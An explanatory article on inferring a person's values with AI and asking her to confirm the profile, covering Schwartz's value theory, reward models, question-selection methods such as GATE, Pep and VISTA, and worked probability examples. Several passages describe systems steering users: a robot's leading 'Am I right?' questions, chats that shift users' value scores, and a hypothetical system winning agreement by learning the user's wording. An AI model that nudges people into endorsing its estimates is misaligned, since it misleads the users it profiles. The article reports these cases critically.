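# Inferring a person's values from their responses and checking the result with that person

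## What it means to infer a person's values and ask whether the result is right

In artificial intelligence research, value inference means using a program to estimate what matters to a person from their messages, answers or choices. Some systems then show the person the estimate and ask whether it is right. Psychologists have long gathered this kind of information with questionnaires, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can work from ordinary conversation. Two user studies from 2026 tried both steps with volunteers. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a month of each participant's chats with an AI companion, and *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used participants' existing chats with people in their lives.

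How much a "yes, that is me" tells anyone about such an estimate depends first of all on what the program is estimating.

### Values, preferences, goals and beliefs

A value, such as fairness or security, is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge options. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one job over another. Yun and colleagues also distinguish values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true. For example, someone may believe that a promotion would mean more travel, and prefer to stay in her current job. A value, perhaps time with her children, connects the belief to the preference, and she may not have mentioned it.

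Goals are closer to values than preferences are. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, note that people often regard goals as strategies for pursuing some value, while preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. Both can therefore change quickly while the value stays the same. If the woman learns that the new job allows her to work from home, her preference may change, even though her children matter to her as much as before.

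It is hard to infer people's values from their choices because many different values can lead to the same preference, and some preferences don't come from values at all. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that putting career ahead of relationships looks the same from outside whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Choices also reflect impulse, habit and addiction. Economists have tried to fix this while still relying on preferences, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction or correcting for known biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide which conditions make a choice unreliable, and that a preference ranking provides no basis for deciding. This is a good reply, and it applies to questions as well as choices. To find out whether someone values integrity, they observe, one has to ask about telling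 the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure, and choosing those questions already requires an idea of what integrity is.

### Two definitions in use

The definition of values supported by the most measurement comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as desirable goals that guide a person's life, apply across situations, and differ in importance between people. Schwartz (2022) adds that values involve feelings, that people use them as standards for judging actions and other people, and that each person ranks their values by priority. This ranking matters most because almost any action serves some values at the expense of others.

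Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours, such as hedonism and stimulation, are compatible, and one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually pull against each other. Because the circle is continuous, researchers can cut it as finely as they like, and the current version has 19 slices:

- independence of thought and independence of action, stimulation, and hedonism;
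- achievement, power over people, power over resources, and face (keeping up one's public image);
- personal security, security of society, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity in the sense of not upsetting others, and humility;
- being dependable towards one's own group, caring for its members, concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance.

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR, measures the values on this list with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". The respondent rates how similar the person in each portrait is to herself, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and researchers average the three ratings for each value. Some people rate nearly everything a 5 or a 6, so researchers can also subtract a respondent's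 overall average from each score to see which values she puts above her others.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) examined answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most of them. Reliability here means that a respondent's answers to the three portraits for one value are consistent. This is useful, but a respondent could still give three consistent answers that all present them too favorably.

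The other definition derives from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". In their example, someone is choosing a restaurant for meeting an old friend. Whether the place is open is only a practical criterion, but whether it allows an intimate conversation is a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour in the friendship.

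Taylor's account is somewhat more demanding than this short formula suggests. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces it to a distinction between weak and strong evaluation. Someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry is evaluating weakly, because she is only following what she feels like, and nothing is lost if she feels like strawberry tomorrow. Someone who drops the ice cream to save a drowning child is evaluating strongly, because she ranks one desire as worthier than the other. She would think less of herself if she stopped caring about drowning children, and she holds herself to that standard whether or not she feels like it. So a person's strongest urge at a given moment may not be one of her values, and a record of what she did may miss a value that she holds but fails to live up to.

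The two definitions lead to different products. A system built on Schwartz's theory yields scores on a fixed list. Klingefjord and colleagues distrust one-word values, and their chatbot interviews people about what they attend to when they make a meaningful choice, then writes this up as a short card. "Honesty" can produce several different cards, because one person watches for the limits of her evidence while another watches for ways a listener might misunderstand her. The definitions also differ on context. Schwartz's questionnaire deliberately names no setting, although he allows that priorities in a particular setting may vary around the general ones. Klingefjord and colleagues consider values highly contextual, and Koo and colleagues, although they use Schwartz's list, build a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. A woman could sensibly reject "achievement comes first"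 as a description of her life but accept it as a description of how she talks to her boss.

### Value learning, human feedback and reward models

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine use evidence to estimate what people value, so that programmers do not have to write the values down in advance. The evidence may be choices, corrections, conversation or answers to questions. The resulting estimate, called the value model, can be a written description, a set of scores, or numbers inside a neural network that nobody can read directly.

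Human feedback is the evidence companies most commonly use to train chatbots. It includes any judgement people make about a system's output, such as a rating, a correction, or a choice of the better of two answers. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) counted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among the most popular ways of aligning language models. In RLHF, paid workers compare or rank possible answers to the same request, and these comparisons are preferences in the strict sense. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write that the dominant practice in the field includes assuming that preferences adequately represent human values. They argue that this assumption leaves out much of what people mean by their values.

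A reward model is a learned function that takes in an answer and returns a single number. It is trained on the comparisons to give higher numbers to the answers that the workers preferred. A second round of training then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores, using the reward model because there are too many answers for the workers to read. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that one can inspect the comparisons and still not see which values they represent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that such methods treat people's preferences as homogeneous and static. The workers never see a description of what the reward model has learned from them.

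### From a person's responses to a verdict

Personal value inference differs on this point because the same person supplies the evidence and sees the result. For example, suppose a woman named Ines has used an AI assistant for some months, and the assistant's software estimates how she weighs career against family.

1. Ines produces responses. She writes about deadlines, a difficult manager, her daughter's school play. If the assistant puts questions to her in order to bring out what she cares about, that is elicitation; here she is mostly just chatting.
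2. The software draws an inference from the responses, and the outcome is a value model in which career outweighs family.
3. The software turns the model into a value profile, a form that Ines can read. It might be a bar chart, or a sentence to the effect that her career generally comes before time with her family.
4. Ines reads the profile and judges whether it reflects her. Her judgement is the user verdict.

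It helps to ask Ines about career and family before she sees the profile. Her answer is a prior self-report. There are then four things to distinguish: Ines's values, the system's model of them, her self-report, and her verdict on the model. The last two are easy to confuse because both come from Ines. But her self-report is about herself, and she gives it before seeing the profile, whereas her verdict is about a description someone else has shown her.

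Any two of the four can agree while a third differs. In the table, the model always puts career first, and the profile describes this accurately.

| Ines's self-report | Her verdict on "career first" | If career does come first for her | If family comes first for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family first | Yes | The profile has told her something she had not admitted or noticed | She has accepted a wrong profile |
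| Family first | No | She has rejected a correct profile, perhaps an unwelcome one | She has caught a mistake |
| Career first | Yes | All four agree | Model, self-report and verdict agree, and all are wrong |
| Career first | No | She disowns a correct description once she sees it in writing | Seeing it in writing makes her correct herself |

A researcher can observe the self-report, the model and the verdict, but nobody can look up which of the two right-hand columns applies, and in every row those columns imply opposite conclusions about the system. The third row is perhaps the most awkward. Suppose Ines works in an office where everyone admires ambition, and she uses the assistant mainly at her desk. Her chats are full of work, she has learned to describe herself as driven, and the profile sounds familiar to her. All three sources agree, but they all draw on the same office talk, so their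 agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

The table also simplifies, because real value models express degrees and there may be no plain fact about what "comes first" for Ines. She might organise most of her weeks around her career but be ashamed to neglect her family. Schwartz's questionnaire and a Taylor-style interview could then give different answers, both defensible. Which answer a system should aim for once it acts on its model is a separate dispute.

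### Why ask the person, and why the answer is still indirect evidence

Ines knows things that no chat log contains, such as whether she stayed late out of ambition or out of fear of her manager, and how she felt when she missed the school play. Yun and colleagues describe individual values as not directly observable, and we have no outside record to check a profile against, as we would check a blood test against a more accurate one. Even if her testimony is flawed, nobody else is as well placed to give it.

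Ines also has a claim to be consulted. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that an AI system is legitimate only if the people it affects recognise and endorse the values that shape it. When they tried their interview procedure with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and they rightly treat this kind of endorsement as evidence of legitimacy. Ines is entitled to object to a machine acting on a description she rejects, even if she is a poor judge of herself. Similarly, her approval can make a profile acceptable to use without making it accurate.

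Asking people about their values would measure those values directly only if people could identify them and report them unchanged. The psychologists who built the questionnaires do not assume that people can. According to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of how values influence their everyday decisions, and become aware of their values when an action brings two cherished ones into conflict. Ines may know very well how she chose when a work trip fell on her daughter's birthday, but have little idea which values influence her decisions on an ordinary day.

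Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that his older survey, which asks people to rate abstract words such as "equality", assumes that they have consciously articulated their values and can report them. The portraits in his later questionnaire assume only that people can recognise their own values in someone else. Researchers then have to work back from the resemblance to the respondent's values. In *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, which uses an earlier version of the questionnaire, the researchers write that they "infer" respondents' values from the people whom respondents call similar to themselves. So a profile from the standard questionnaire, the natural yardstick for an AI-made profile, is also inferred from responses.

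It also has to allow for people's wish to look good. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that the PVQ-RR offers four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity because people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important. They also have respondents compare the person in the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the person, because the second comparison might draw attention to prominent parts of their self-image that have nothing to do with values.

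By that reasoning, a person's verdict on their own profile should be less reliable than a questionnaire answer. Each portrait in the questionnaire describes one narrow trait of a stranger, while a profile is a finished account of Ines herself, which she will first compare with her self-image. She also has to decide what the software means by "career" and how large an error justifies a "no".

The procedure may change the values it is meant to infer. Participants in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues said they came out with a better idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered values they already held, or they may have settled on an attractive wording with a chatbot's help. A "yes" at the end of the interview would not show which had happened.

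## How a system gathers evidence of what a person values

In the example above, Ines's assistant had only her chats as evidence. It could also have given her a questionnaire, shown her pairs of options, interviewed her, or had a language model write new questions as it went along. The method largely determines which of her values can show up in the evidence.

A questionnaire such as Schwartz's fixes the questions and possible answers in advance for everyone, so Ines's scores can be compared with other people's. But if her honest answer to a portrait is "at work yes, at home no", she has no way to record it.

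It takes Ines less effort to say which of two options she prefers, and her answer can guide the system's next question, as *Preference Construction* (2025) describes. However, her choice doesn't include the reason for it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) studied people's reasons using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people chose between chatbot answers and explained their choices in their own words. A language model sorted the explanations into categories such as value alignment, fluency, factual accuracy and helpfulness. Even when the conversation was about values or a controversial subject, people chose mostly on general quality. If Ines prefers one of two answers about childcare, she may have found it better written.

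### Asking for reasons

A system can ask people why they make their choices. In laddering, an interview technique from consumer research, the interviewer repeats some version of "why is that important to you?" until the answers reach a value. The technique is based on the means-end chain model, in which people choose things for their consequences and want those consequences because of their values. For example, Ines might say that she likes running because it clears her head, and that she wants a clear head because it makes her more patient with her daughter in the evening. The chatbot interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues are also designed to find out what motivates a choice.

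In *Effectiveness of Conversational Robots Capable of Estimating and Modeling User Values*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) built a short version of this interview into a humanlike robot and tried it with 35 people. The robot asked each person about their hobbies and why they liked them. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then turned each reason into percentages for ten values from an older version of Schwartz's list.

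The robot asked "why" only once per hobby, and people gave reasons like "because it excites me", which adds little to the fact that they like it. Four likes or dislikes were also too few for the statistics, so GPT-4 extended them to 30 and made up the reasons. Most of the material behind each person's value scores therefore came from GPT-4. Participants later confirmed 64% of its guesses about what they liked and disliked, compared with 50% expected by chance.

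### Letting a language model write the questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more flexible method, Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE). The paper sorts existing methods by whether the system can adapt its questions to earlier answers and whether the person can answer freely. Labeling a fixed set of examples allows neither. A person who writes a description of what she wants can express herself freely, but the system doesn't ask follow-up questions. GATE combines free answers with follow-up questions.

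The procedure is simple. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, along with an instruction to write the question that will reveal the most beyond what it has already asked. The person answers, the answer joins the transcript, and this continues for five minutes. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question:

- a concrete case for the person to judge, such as a made-up article that she might or might not want to read;
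- a yes-or-no question, such as whether she enjoys articles about health;
- an open question, such as what her hobbies are and why they captivate her.

They had also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or followed the latest answer and lost track of the task.

To test what GPT-4 had learned, Li and colleagues asked each participant to judge a set of new cases. GPT-4 read only that person's transcript and estimated the probability that she would say yes to each case. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to her actual answer. An estimated 80% chance of yes scores 0.8 if she says yes and 0.2 if she says no. They tracked how much this score rose over the five minutes and used the area under the curve, so a method that raises the score quickly ranks above one that reaches the same level later. The study had 388 participants, mostly in groups of about 30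 for each combination of task and method.

| Task | What participants judged | Open questions compared with a description the user wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Article recommendation | Whether they would read each of 16 articles | Better |
| Moral reasoning | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in each of 28 situations | No significant difference |
| Email validation | Whether each of 54 strings looks like a valid email address | Better |

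The moral task is the closest of the three to values, and on it the new method only matched the old one. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that GATE methods "outperform existing prompting and labeling methods". They changed this to the fairer "match or outperform" in the version published at the ICLR conference (2025). Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest difference either way, and Li and colleagues describe their moral task as very simplistic. When they looked only at the scores after five minutes, many of the advantages were no longer statistically significant, so questioning seems to help mainly by getting useful information early.

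Still, people are not very good at describing themselves unaided. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who described their reading tastes rated the coverage of their description at 5.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. In the moral task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

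### Choosing the most informative question

GATE leaves it to GPT-4 to judge which question is most informative. There is also a mathematical way to decide, which *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) takes from work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. The system begins with several candidate value models, written θ, and a probability for each. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), which is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer a:

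EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σₐ P(a | q) · H(θ | q, a)

Suppose the assistant considers just two models of Ines, "career first" and "family first", and gives each a probability of 50%. It can ask her one of two questions. The first two rows of the table are assumptions about how people with each set of values would answer, and the rest follows from them.

| | "Do you want to do your job well?" | "Would you take a work trip on your daughter's birthday?" |
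|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if career comes first | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of yes if family comes first | 85% | 20% |
| Overall chance of yes | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of "career first" after a yes | 53% | 80% |
| Probability of "career first" after a no | 25% | 20% |
| Average remaining uncertainty | 0.98 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.02 bits | 0.28 bits |

Almost everyone wants to do their job well, so a yes to the first question barely changes the probabilities. A no would be quite informative, but only one person in ten would give that answer. The birthday question is expected to provide about 13 times as much information.

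These figures are only as accurate as the response model, the assumption about how values lead to answers. Suppose many mothers who put family first would still go on the trip because they are afraid of their manager, so the chance that such a mother says yes is really 60%. The birthday question is then worth only 0.03 bits. Software that still assumes 20% will give "career first" a probability of 80% after a yes, when the correct figure is 57%. The formula also compares only the candidates on the list. If Ines cares most about financial security, which is not on the list, the software cannot infer that from either question.

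*APRICOT* (2024) describes a robot that learns a user's preferences. A language model writes yes-or-no questions, then simulates a user with each candidate preference to estimate the probability of each reply. The robot picks the best next question at each turn. *Preference Construction* instead plans for the information that a whole series of questions will yield, because a question can be useful mainly for the questions it lets the system ask next.

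### Pep, and who answered its questions

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, use the same mathematics to learn more from a few questions. Their system, Pep, is for an assistant that knows nothing yet about its user. A request may involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, such as how formal or detailed the reply should be. A given user cares about two to four of these, and Pep can ask about only five.

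Before meeting the user, Pep learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who dislike a conversational tone may tend to want formal definitions. It then asks the new user about one preference and updates its estimate of what kind of user this is by Bayes' rule:

P(z | answers so far) ∝ P(latest answer | question, z) · P(z | earlier answers)

Pep represents the user's general type as a variable, z. Each answer makes the types that fit it more probable, which changes Pep's predictions for every preference it hasn't asked about. Pep chooses the next question either by information gain or by which preference it can predict with the least certainty. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole preference profile, which a language model uses to write the reply.

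Bose and colleagues compare Pep with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, with only a score for the final reply as feedback. They report that Pep reached 80.8% alignment with users' stated preferences, against 68.5% for the other model, with three to five times fewer interactions. Pep needed 2.5 times fewer interactions on mathematics problems and 7 times fewer on medical ones. On the other two sets, the reinforcement-learning model asked 15 questions and still did worse than Pep did with one. It also adapted poorly to users' answers, and on the mathematics problems it asked every user the same questions.

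Pep's 80.8% measures the quality of its replies, not the share of preferences it got right. A reply scores 0 if it is as good as one written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, and 100 if it is as good as one written with the complete profile. Bose and colleagues also tested a system that asked no questions and assumed that everybody had average preferences. It averaged 75.5 over the same four sets of problems, which is better than reinforcement learning and only about five points behind Pep. Choosing the questions contributed little to Pep's score, since Pep did about as well with six random questions as with five chosen ones. Most of its success comes from knowing what other users are like.

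A language model played each user and answered Pep's questions, with instructions to be brief, stay consistent and not make up preferences beyond those on its list. The users came from *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark with computer-generated personas. In the benchmark, a language model also decides which preferences are relevant to a task, and human annotators checked 20 scenarios. Bose and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with human judgements support the benchmark's methods, but they accept that real users would be noisier and less consistent, and might change their minds.

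That matters more for values than for tone or level of detail. Li and colleagues also ran GATE with simulated users. The methods that did well with simulated users generally did well with real users on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on moral reasoning. Pep is good evidence that learning how preferences go together reduces the number of questions a system needs to ask, but weak evidence that five questions would uncover what Ines values.

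### Subjects that never come up

Ordinary conversation avoids the artificiality of these questions, and the month of chats that Yun and colleagues collected shows that it can supply plenty of text. But what people talk about depends on their circumstances. Ines, for example, uses her assistant at the office. If she never mentions religion, she may not care about it, or she may consider it too important to discuss with software she uses for work. Yun and colleagues' participants suggested learning someone's values by asking about family relationships, passions, life plans, and the best and worst choices the person had made. Many people could chat with an assistant for a month without mentioning half of these subjects.

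Active questioning helps, but it can get stuck on one topic. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to go for breadth and never to assume that an answer was complete. When they gave the same job to Mixtral, an openly available model, one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral then asked question after question about emergency shelters and societal collapse. When the user finally asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

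A fixed list of topics avoids such loops, but it covers only what its designers thought of. Pep could learn that a user wants a formal tone, but not that she would rather not use an assistant at all. Pep also fills gaps with what is typical of similar people, which works well on average but badly for anyone unusual. If most people who write about deadlines put career first, it may infer that Ines does too, even if she never said so. A value profile should at least mark which of its claims are based on something the person said.

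Users can't always point out what is missing, either. Bose and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman who asks what to take for a headache and doesn't know that ibuprofen could harm her baby. She won't mention her pregnancy unless the assistant asks. Similarly, Ines may not mention that she looks after her father on Sundays if she takes it for granted.

### Leading questions

A system can also prompt the answer it receives by suggesting it. Sakamoto and colleagues print a conversation in which a participant says they are not into dancing because they are bad at physical activity. The robot replies that the participant must therefore value thinking and acting independently, and asks, "Am I right?" The participant agrees. The robot then says that the participant values conservation, Schwartz's term for a group of values that includes security and tradition, and the participant answers,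 "More or less, yes."

The reasoning is poor, and the phrasing makes it awkward to disagree. Across the study, participants agreed with 78% of such statements when the robot used its own estimates and 61% when it picked the values at random, so the estimates did add something. Even so, a system that saved these answers as new evidence would be learning largely from its own suggestions. It would do better to ask what the participant disliked about dancing.

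Even without leading questions, a conversation with a system may change how a person answers questions about their values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. Afterwards, participants who had chatted scored 0.31 to 0.43 points higher than the others on personal as opposed to social values in Schwartz's questionnaire, mainly because achievement and power gained importance. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared.

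Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that GATE's questions had changed people's judgements. But they compared the share of yes answers in whole groups, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Their comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes writing down its views. Rahman and colleagues measured the same people several times, so their result deserves more weight. If Ines fills in a questionnaire right after a long chat about her promotion, her answers may partly reflect the chat.

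### Values formed in the act of answering

A person's answer can shift temporarily only if they had a settled answer to begin with. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff doubted that people always do, in a 1991 article on value elicitation subtitled "Is There Anything in There?" In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the method of asking helps determine the result.

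Slovic's best-known evidence comes from a study he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, one with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24, and the other with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people choosing between bets attend mainly to the chances of winning, while people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough.

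Preference reversals were bad news for economists, who base their account of human behaviour on preferences and have mostly rejected asking people about them (Fischhoff and Manski, 2000, *Elicitation of Preferences*). David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and participants might behave oddly around them. They paid people according to their answers and had economists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted. Robert Reilly reduced them somewhat by putting the money on the desk in front of participants. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

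That last result limits Slovic's conclusion, because it shows that people can become consistent when they have practice and something to lose. But it doesn't show that they had a consistent preference at the start, and nobody gets that kind of training in describing their values. A later experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman supports a milder reading. In it, 90% of the reversals came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and only 10% from circular preferences. People were mostly consistent within one way of answering, and most of the inconsistency appeared when the experimenters compared two.

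Ines's values are probably more settled than a gambler's opinion of two strange bets. She has had years to find out that she loves her daughter, and rewording a question is unlikely to change that. But if someone asks how much career she would give up for how much family time, particularly in a situation she has never faced, she may well work out her answer on the spot, and a different question could lead her to a different answer.

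A system can check whether a person's answers depend on the type of question by asking in more than one way. If Ines puts family first when she rates portraits and career first when she chooses between job offers, more questions of either kind will make the system more confident but won't bring the two answers closer.

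## How responses are turned into a value model, and what they leave undecided

A system has to turn Ines's choices, questionnaire answers or chats into an estimate of her values. It can work backwards from her choices, using a formula that links values to choices. It can also have a language model score her writing for each value.

### Working backwards from choices

The usual formula is the logistic choice model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when it compares two options. Each option has a utility U, a number for how good it is by the person's values. The probability that she chooses A over B is

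P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(A) − U(B)]))

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the two options are equally good, and it rises towards 100% as A gets better. The number β is the choice sensitivity. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very high β takes the better option nearly every time. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make them mostly when the options are close in value.

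Suppose a promotion scores 3 for career and 1 for family, while Ines's current job scores 1 for career and 2 for family. The "career first" model multiplies career scores by 0.8 and family scores by 0.2, and the "family first" model swaps the two weights.

| | Career first | Family first |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the promotion | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Utility of her present job | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gap in favour of the promotion | 1.4 | −0.4 |
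| Chance that she takes it, if β is 1 | 80% | 40% |

The assistant begins with a probability of 50% for each model, and Ines takes the promotion. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "career first" becomes

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.67

A second choice of the same kind would raise it to 80%. The software would have reached about 80% after the first choice alone if its designers had set β to 3, but only 60% if they had set it to 0.5. The designers have to decide how reliable her choices are before they can infer anything from them. They also have to score each option, and if Ines wants the higher salary for her daughter's sake, a family score of 1 for the promotion is too low.

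### Scoring what a person writes

Ines's chats contain few choices as tidy as this one, but plenty of remarks that seem to express a value. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values based on Generative Psychometrics*, score such remarks in four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into short pieces.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reads each piece and lists statements of what the writer cares about, for example that everyone deserves equal rights.
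3. A second language model, which Ye and colleagues trained for the purpose, decides whether a statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, the score is the probability that the statement supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it.
4. The program averages the scores for each value over all the person's statements.

Older tools count words from a fixed list. In one example, a pupil is delighted by a teacher's praise and also mentions finding some money. The word-counting tool misses her wish for achievement because she uses none of the listed words for it, and it treats "money" as a sign of her values. The language model avoids both errors.

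The evidence that the scores capture people's values is weaker. Ye and colleagues applied their method to 791 blogs and found that 87% of the scores for single statements were consistent with the writer's average. That would also happen if the model tended to score almost any text as showing kindness. They then compared their results with those of a word-counting tool. For the same four broad groups of values, the correlations were between 0.04 and 0.09, so a blogger's score from one tool is almost no help in predicting the score from the other. Ye and colleagues count these figures in their favour because theory predicts positive correlations, but correlations this small are weak support. One of the tools may be much better than the other, and asking the bloggers about their values would have helped to show whether that was so.

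Human readers don't provide a clear standard either. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from the social network X, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Participants first received training and had to pass a short test. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality in it, and nobody saw tradition. But they disagreed about humility, which some found in the reminder not to judge other people too quickly.

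For each post, Epstein and colleagues calculated how similarly two readers ranked the 19 values, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The average between readers was 0.20. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with individual readers even less, at 0.17. After further training on posts that people had rated similarly, it reached 0.29, so people agreed with it more than with one another. A personalised version, which also used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions, reached 0.33.

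Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that these figures exaggerate the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two readers each find a single value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is slightly below zero even though they agree about the other 17. On the original scale, individual readers differed from the consensus by 1.1 points on average, which is still considerable when many ratings are 0.

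Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value was related to how much of it they saw in the posts. So when Ines reads a profile based on her chats, she relies on her own interpretation of the chats and of words like "achievement". The personalised version did best because it learned how each person interprets what they read. A system could use the same technique to get more "yes" verdicts from Ines by learning what she means by "achievement", without learning anything new about what she values.

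### VISTA and its two correlations

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) combines a choice model with a language model. It rewrites each survey answer as a first-person statement, such as "religion is important in my life", and converts the statement into numbers that represent its meaning. A neural network then estimates the person's position on 32 unlabelled scales. It gives a most likely position and a margin of uncertainty for each scale, so the value model is a probability distribution. A second network uses the position to assign a utility to any new statement, and the logistic formula turns the utilities into choice probabilities.

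Xu and colleagues trained these networks on American and British answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about religion, politics, morality and other subjects. Because the second network works with the meaning of a statement, it can also make predictions about statements that weren't in the survey.

VISTA uses the uncertainty to choose its questions. It draws 64 possible positions from the distribution and looks for the question that is expected to reveal the most about the answers it has to predict. This measure differs from the information gain described earlier, which also counts information about a person's values that makes no difference to those answers. VISTA stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction of what the first was expected to reveal.

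On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gain that the person's full set of answers would have brought. That full gain is small, though. VISTA beat a standard adaptive test by 1.65 percentage points, or about 51% of the full gain, which implies that the full gain is only about three points.

A third network turns the 32 numbers into a steering vector, a list of numbers that VISTA adds to the signals at a language model's tenth layer while the model processes a question. This shifts the model's answers towards those the person would give, without changing the model. Ines would not have to put her survey answers into every prompt.

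Xu and colleagues found the main direction in which the steering vectors differ from person to person. On the World Values Survey, this direction was roughly a scale of religious traditionalism. They placed each new respondent along the direction twice, once using the person's real answers and once using the answers that the steered language model predicted for them. The two placements had a correlation of 0.73 on the World Values Survey and 0.59 on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans.

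Based on the squared correlations, the predictions account for about half of the variation between people on the World Values Survey and about a third on PrimeX. The World Values Survey result is a real achievement, since the language model without steering gives everyone the same score. But VISTA had around 130 answers from each person for that result, rather than eight. The PrimeX scale measures how safe or dangerous a person thinks the world is, which is a belief rather than a value.

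The correlations are also weak evidence of how well the model predicts single answers. On PrimeX, VISTA's value model predicted 63.2% of answers correctly, compared with 61.5% when it treated everyone as average. Nobody showed the respondents their profiles, which in any case consist of 32 unnamed numbers. Xu and colleagues stress that survey answers are not the same as behaviour.

### One probability, three explanations

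Better predictions would not determine the utility gap and β separately. Suppose the assistant knows that Ines agrees to a certain kind of work trip exactly 73.1% of the time when her manager asks. The logistic formula depends only on the utility gap multiplied by β, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731, so any two values whose product is 1 fit perfectly.

| Utility gap in favour of going | Choice sensitivity β | Chance that she goes | What it would mean |
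|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | She wants to go, and her choices follow her wishes fairly closely |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.731 | She wants to go twice as much, but chooses more erratically |
| −1 | −1 | 0.731 | She would rather stay at home, and tends to choose against her wishes |

Observing a thousand more trips would only confirm the 73.1%. Observing other kinds of choice doesn't help either if every utility gap doubles in the second case and reverses in the third.

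An assistant that only books trips for Ines can ignore the difference between the first two rows, because she wants to go in both. The difference matters if the assistant has to weigh her wishes against her husband's. Confusing the third row with the first is more serious, because the assistant would then help Ines do more of what she dislikes.

A negative sensitivity can be ordinary in one part of Ines's life. If her manager presses hardest about the trips nobody wants, and she is afraid to refuse him, she may most often accept the trips she would most like to avoid. A negative sensitivity would be absurd as a description of her whole life, because she would have to order the meals she hates and avoid her friends.

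### What unlimited evidence leaves open

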